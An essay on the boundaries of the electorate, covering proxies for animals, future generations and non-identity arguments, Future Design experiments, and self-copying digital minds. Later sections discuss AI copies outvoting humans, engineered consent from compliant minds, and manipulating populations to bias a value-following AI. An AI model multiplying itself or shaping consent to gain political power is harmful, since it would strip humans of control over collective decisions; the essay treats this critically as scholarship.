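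Crabs cannot contradict the people who decide what they are owed, and no one on a panel about crabs can draw on the experience of having been one. When men claimed to vote on behalf of their households, their wives could at least contradict them, and some people who cannot speak for themselves later regain the ability. Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Staff presumed she was unconscious and did not explain her treatment. After she recovered, she described how frightening and painful it had been to have her airways cleared by suction. Birch would put people like her on a panel about patients who are still unresponsive.

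Animals' behavior can still provide evidence against what their proxies claim. If a proxy claimed that octopuses did not mind acid injections, Crook's experiment would be strong evidence against the claim, because the octopuses avoided the place where they had received them. Similar experiments could test whether hens would work to get out of a cage. Requiring proxies to base their claims on such evidence, and to defend them in public, would make it harder for whoever appointed the proxies to control what they said. But an experiment can show only what an animal chooses among the options people give it, so it can't show how much money a restaurant should spend to spare a crab a minute of pain.

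Proxies would have an easier job with octopus farming, which Birch thinks governments should ban. Octopuses are mostly solitary. They attack one another when crowded and sometimes eat their own arms under stress. Keeping each one in a separate, stimulating tank would cost too much for a commercial farm. A proxy who knew these facts could object to the farm without claiming to know much about an octopus's inner life. The farm's owner might answer that a ban would mean the octopuses he planned to breed would never live, and that no experiment could show which outcome they would choose.

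## Voters who will exist only if the decision goes one way

A decision can change an electorate either by recognising beings who already exist or by causing new ones to exist. Swiss women existed whichever side won the 1959 vote, and the men could decide only whether to recognise their claim. The octopuses on a planned farm will live only if the government allows the farm, so a ban would leave their proxies with nobody to represent. Governments also cause new people to exist whenever a policy influences how many children people have or when they have them. Anyone who could copy an artificial mind that had a vote could deliberately create new voters much faster.

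### Why distant people are hard to affect

Suppose a government buries nuclear waste cheaply, and the waste leaks in three hundred years. The all-affected principle seems to require that the people who live then have a say in the decision, but they can't take part. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, considers the reply that we should include everyone we can. He objects that the people left out may be the most affected, so the vote might unfairly favour those included, and it might then be better to include nobody.

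Tännsjö himself answers that the waste hardly affects anyone so far in the future. A different policy would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that after three centuries a community would contain nobody who would have lived under both policies. Suppose Ines grows up near the leak and falls ill, but her life is still well worth living. If the government had stored the waste safely, she would never have existed, so safe storage would not have made her healthier. Tännsjö concludes that the policy does not affect her in the ordinary sense of the word. It does not affect the people who would have lived in her place either, since they never exist.

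The argument has exceptions. Tännsjö accepts that if he hid a tin of poisoned food and someone ate it many generations later, he would have harmed that person. A leak in forty years would also harm people who are infants today, because they exist under either policy. So the argument excludes distant generations from the electorate but not today's children, whom he expects our ordinary concern for close descendants to protect.

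Tännsjö still thinks it is wrong to dispose of the waste badly. In his view, an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, for instance because it reduces total well-being. But a vote that only combines people's interests can't reflect a wrong that harms nobody's interests.

### Ten million against six million

Suppose a country must choose between a growth policy and a conservation policy. In three centuries, growth would produce 10 million people with fairly good lives, while conservation would produce 6 million different people with better ones. If people vote according to their interests, each group would vote for the policy that produced it, because its members would never have lived under the other.

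| Future people who count | Votes for growth | Votes for conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Those who will exist if the country chooses growth | 10 million | 0 |
| Those who will exist if it chooses conservation | 0 | 6 million |
| Everyone whom either policy could produce | 10 million | 6 million |

If only the people who will actually exist count, each policy wins unanimously among the people it would produce. Adding the votes of people alive now doesn't easily break the tie. Suppose the country has 4 million voters now, and three-quarters of them want conservation. When they vote together with the people the chosen policy would produce, growth still wins by 11 million to 3 million if it is chosen, and conservation wins by 9 million to 1 million if it is chosen. The narrow and wide views about group B supported themselves in a similar way, but B's members existed and could complain if they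 lost, while the 6 million people whom growth prevents from existing cannot.

Tännsjö uses a similar example to test what would happen if future people had representatives. One policy produces ten billion very happy people, and the other produces eleven billion whose lives are barely worth living. If only those who will exist have representatives, the representatives will say their constituents are pleased whichever policy we choose. If everyone who could exist has a representative, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion, which seems even worse to him.

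Giving people more votes when they have more at stake would help only in some cases. If a life under growth is worth 2 units, a life under conservation is worth 5, and never existing is worth 0, conservation wins by 30 million units to 20 million. But growth would win if it produced more than 15 million people, and with enough people it would win even if their lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it because he is a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being. He recognises that many people don't accept it, and that weighting votes this way would make democratic institutions carry out his moral theory.

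He therefore thinks that in decisions about the distant future we should start treating democracy as a way of finding the right answer rather than a way of combining interests. He relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a large group is more likely to be right than a small one if its members judge independently and are right more often than not. If fifteen people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 21 per cent if each has only a 40 per cent chance. Living voters gain from cheap waste disposal, and if this biases most of them, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

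One clear advantage of this approach is that people can reject a policy even if they owe their existence to it. Ines may be glad to be alive and still think the government should have stored the waste safely, just as someone whose grandparents met because of a war can condemn the war. Each policy is sure to win among the people it brings into existence only if they vote for their own interests. If they voted on which policy was right, the 10 million might prefer conservation.

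Asking whether the people a policy creates would welcome it can also rule out some policies. Tännsjö imagines a policy that creates many people so miserable that their lives are not worth living, and expects them to ask why we did this to them. He still finds it hard to say that we affected them, since otherwise they would never have lived. But their protest seems a good reason to reject the policy, whether or not we say that we affected them.

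In *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that whether to include future people depends on why democracy is valuable. If it is valuable because people from all parts of society discuss things freely, people who don't exist yet can hardly improve the discussion. If it is valuable because it leads to fair distribution, and we owe future people a fair share, the case for including them is much stronger.

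### A seat for posterity

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed in 1983 that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, with full power to make laws. They compared these representatives to trustees, who already look after the interests of unborn descendants. Andrew Dobson later took up the proposal. Tännsjö replies that future generations could never hold such representatives responsible, which ordinary political representation requires.

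The representatives would also need to know which future people they spoke for. Suppose a parliament has 80 elected members, who favour growth over conservation by 45 to 35, and 20 members for posterity. If those 20 speak for the people growth would produce, growth wins by 65 to 35. If they speak for the people conservation would produce, conservation wins by 55 to 45. A trustee for a family's unborn heirs can avoid this problem by protecting the estate for whoever inherits it. The members for posterity could likewise try to ensure a decent life for whoever exists. They would then have a clear task when a policy threatened to make the country uninhabitable, but growth and conservation might both meet this standard.

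Researchers in Japan have tested what happens when someone in a small group speaks for the future. In *Future Design*, Tatsuyoshi Saijo (2018) asks what social systems would leave later generations a sustainable society, and discusses one method in which living people act as an "imaginary future generation". The Future Design Research Center traces the idea to a dinner in Massachusetts in March 2012, after a seminar on a method for resolving social dilemmas. One guest pointed out that the method left out future people, and another recalled that the Iroquois, when making important decisions, would imagine themselves seven generations ahead and consider the present from there.

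Kamijo and colleagues tried the method in a laboratory game, described in *Negotiating with the Future*. Players sat in groups of three, each group representing a different generation, and had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. In some groups, one player had to negotiate on behalf of future generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* reports that 60 per cent of these groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of the groups without such a negotiator.

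An extra vote for the future could explain most of this large increase, even if the representatives persuaded nobody. Suppose that each group voted by majority, and that each ordinary player independently had a 35 per cent chance of preferring the sustainable option. About 28 per cent of groups would then choose it. If one player in each group always voted for it, a group would reject it only when both of the others did, which would happen about 42 per cent of the time. The share choosing it would rise to 58 per cent. This is a rough estimate, since real players influenced each other by talking, and some representatives may have given in. If the extra vote does explain most of the increase, the effect might be smaller in a parliament, where twenty seats out of a hundred would carry much less weight than one out of three.

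The game also leaves out the problem of identity. The players in the later groups would exist whatever earlier groups chose, so a representative could speak for them without wondering who they would be. Researchers have since held workshops in a Japanese municipality where groups playing a future generation negotiated with groups representing the present. The participants faced real decisions, but no workshop can let them consult the people they are playing.

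### Minds that multiply

With artificial minds, the choice of whose views count can determine whether some possible voters ever exist. Seth Baum considers a machine like Yudkowsky's, which acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. He cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing people. If people still felt this way on reflection, the machine might never allow posthumans, people greatly enhanced by technology. If its builders gave posthumans standing in advance, it would have to balance their wish to exist against humans' wish to stay human. Baum finds it ironic that some supporters of Yudkowsky's idea would give standing only to humanity but hope that humanity becomes posthuman.

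Suppose 60 of 100 humans oppose creating 50 posthumans. As with groups A and B, the plan loses if only the humans count. It wins if the posthumans count in advance, and they then come into existence and approve. The cases differ because excluding B could damage lives that its members already had, while posthumans who never exist have no lives to damage. It is also hard to see why the machine should count these 50 and not every other kind of being it might create, including beings who would exist only if the posthumans did not.

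Copying raises a more practical problem. Suppose that 100 humans vote alongside one artificial mind, every copy of it gets a vote, and the number of copies doubles every hour. After seven hours there are 128 copies, enough to outvote all the humans. Baum observes that bacteria also outnumber us, but that only AIs could combine such numbers with intelligence equal to or greater than ours.

He still thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny AIs a vote just because they would win. He compares this to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by never building AIs that deserve standing. Baum replies that these may be some of the most capable and useful systems, so not building them could be a large loss.

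The comparison with apartheid is strong if the AIs have their own lives and interests and happen to be numerous. It is weaker if someone made a million copies the night before an election, because nobody created black South Africans to win a vote. But the copies did not choose their maker's plan, and excluding them would penalise them for it, much as New Caledonia's rules penalise a nurse for a settlement policy she had no part in.

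Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the problem would go beyond elections, because ordinary democratic principles would also give a digital supermajority control over taxes, welfare payments and property. An equal basic income could fall below what a human needs to survive, because digital minds could be cheaper to keep alive and far more numerous. If humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds, making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, Shulman and Bostrom expect that governments would limit births, for instance through quotas or by making parents deposit money for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop whoever could afford the most clones from winning elections.

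In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also tentatively propose that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Minds with the same moral status need not have the same political power, and they suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less, to reduce the incentive to make them.

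They also show why approval from created minds can be poor evidence. They think AIs that can judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it, but warn that engineered consent is not reliable protection. One unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members would all agree to their treatment. If its maker also designed it to favour the rule that gave it a vote, its support would be evidence only of what the maker wanted.

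### Changing society to change its vote

An electorate can change through deaths as well as births. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines how people could change who belongs to a society in order to influence a machine that follows its combined values. In his starkest example, a group kills everyone who disagrees with it. If the machine follows the values of everyone still alive, it will then adopt the killers' values.

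He also imagines two countries, one that spends its money on AI and one that spends it on weapons. The first builds a powerful machine and gives standing to every living human. The second kills everyone in the first, and the machine then follows the values of the survivors. An attacker might also miscalculate and start a nuclear war that devastates its own country. A generous rule about who counts can therefore create a reason for violence if it covers only whoever is alive when it is applied.

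Some of these changes have already happened. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, many more people today would hold Indigenous values, which tend to give greater weight to future generations and to nature. Those killings would therefore affect the decisions of a machine that counted only the living. Governments have also tried to influence who is born. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of particular groups in many countries. With AIs, he notes, creating new members of society could be as simple as copying software onto another machine.

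Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values in a way the actor prefers, so he counts the campaign for women's suffrage as a good manipulation. One could test whether a manipulation is good by asking whether society's existing procedure supports it, whether it leads to a better account of who should count, or whether it is right according to a separate moral theory. Murdering opponents fails the first test wherever a legitimate procedure has outlawed murder. But it may pass the second if only living adults should count, because the victims are no longer among them. In a dictatorship whose laws did not come from collective choice, it might fail only the third.

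This is a strong reason against using the resulting population's wishes as the only standard. Baum suggests that a machine could mainly pursue a fixed goal, such as the total well-being of all who have experiences, and follow society's wishes where doing so reduces well-being only slightly. The builders would then have to choose the goal themselves. Total well-being would also give them a reason to create as many happy minds as possible, so the problem of numbers would remain.

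### Making copies worth less

Suppose that 100 humans vote on a plan, with 60 against it and 40 for it. One of its supporters then makes 99 copies of herself, who all agree with her. The result depends on how much the copies' votes count.

| Rule | For the plan | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has a vote | 139 votes | 60 votes |
| Copies as a group hold half of all voting power | 70% | 30% |
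| Copies as a group hold a tenth of it | 46% | 54% |
| Each person may make one copy, and only supporters do | 80 votes | 60 votes |
| A maker shares her vote with her copies | 40 votes | 60 votes |

Baum cites the United States Senate, where each state has two members whatever its population, as a precedent for giving groups fixed shares. Under such a rule, making more copies would not increase the copies' total power. But in this case the plan wins if the copies' share is above one-sixth, so whoever sets the share can decide the result. A maker might also claim that a slightly altered copy belongs to a new group with its own share.

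Shares of resources may be easier to agree on than shares of votes. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that could gain enormously from them, and 0.01 per cent to humans. The digital minds would lose almost nothing, and humans might get more than 90 per cent of what they could hope for, because digital minds could make the world so rich. The bargain would be hard to keep once one side could outvote the other. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, but this raises the problem of engineered consent again.

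Limits on creating voters would let every copy keep a full vote. In the LessWrong discussion *Ideas wanted: democracy in an em world* (an "em" is a computer emulation of a human brain), a commenter thinks that one vote per copy would mean either severe limits on copying or a huge majority of copies without votes. Existing voters would set the limit, and they could use it to keep out minds likely to disagree with them. Among humans, similar power over reproduction has led to forced sterilisation.

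Splitting the maker's vote between her and her copies works best against copying for political gain, because it removes the advantage however many copies she makes. But after twenty years, a copy may have her own work, friends and opinions and still hold only a hundredth of a vote. A rule could increase each copy's weight as she became more independent, but a patient maker would then create her supporters early. It is also unclear how many people the copies are while they still think alike. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too close to human models, as though the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could be adapted to digital minds without rethinking its basic concepts.

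Proxies could speak for minds that do not exist yet. Setting the proxies' total number of votes in advance would stop a policy from gaining support by producing more people, so growth would get no advantage from its 10 million. But the proxies would still need a way to choose between the 10 million and the 6 million. Someone who valued total well-being would give them different instructions from someone who wanted each life to go as well as possible. An artificial mind could take over from its proxy once it existed, and might say it had never wanted what the proxy asked for.

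Humans would probably write the first rules, before any copy could vote on them. Drawing on Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with humans, they could check their own bias by asking whether they would accept the same rule if they could duplicate themselves. A voter who expected to copy her own mind one day would have a personal reason to answer carefully. The check is less useful for minds very unlike ours, because a human voter might not recognise their interests by imagining herself in their place.
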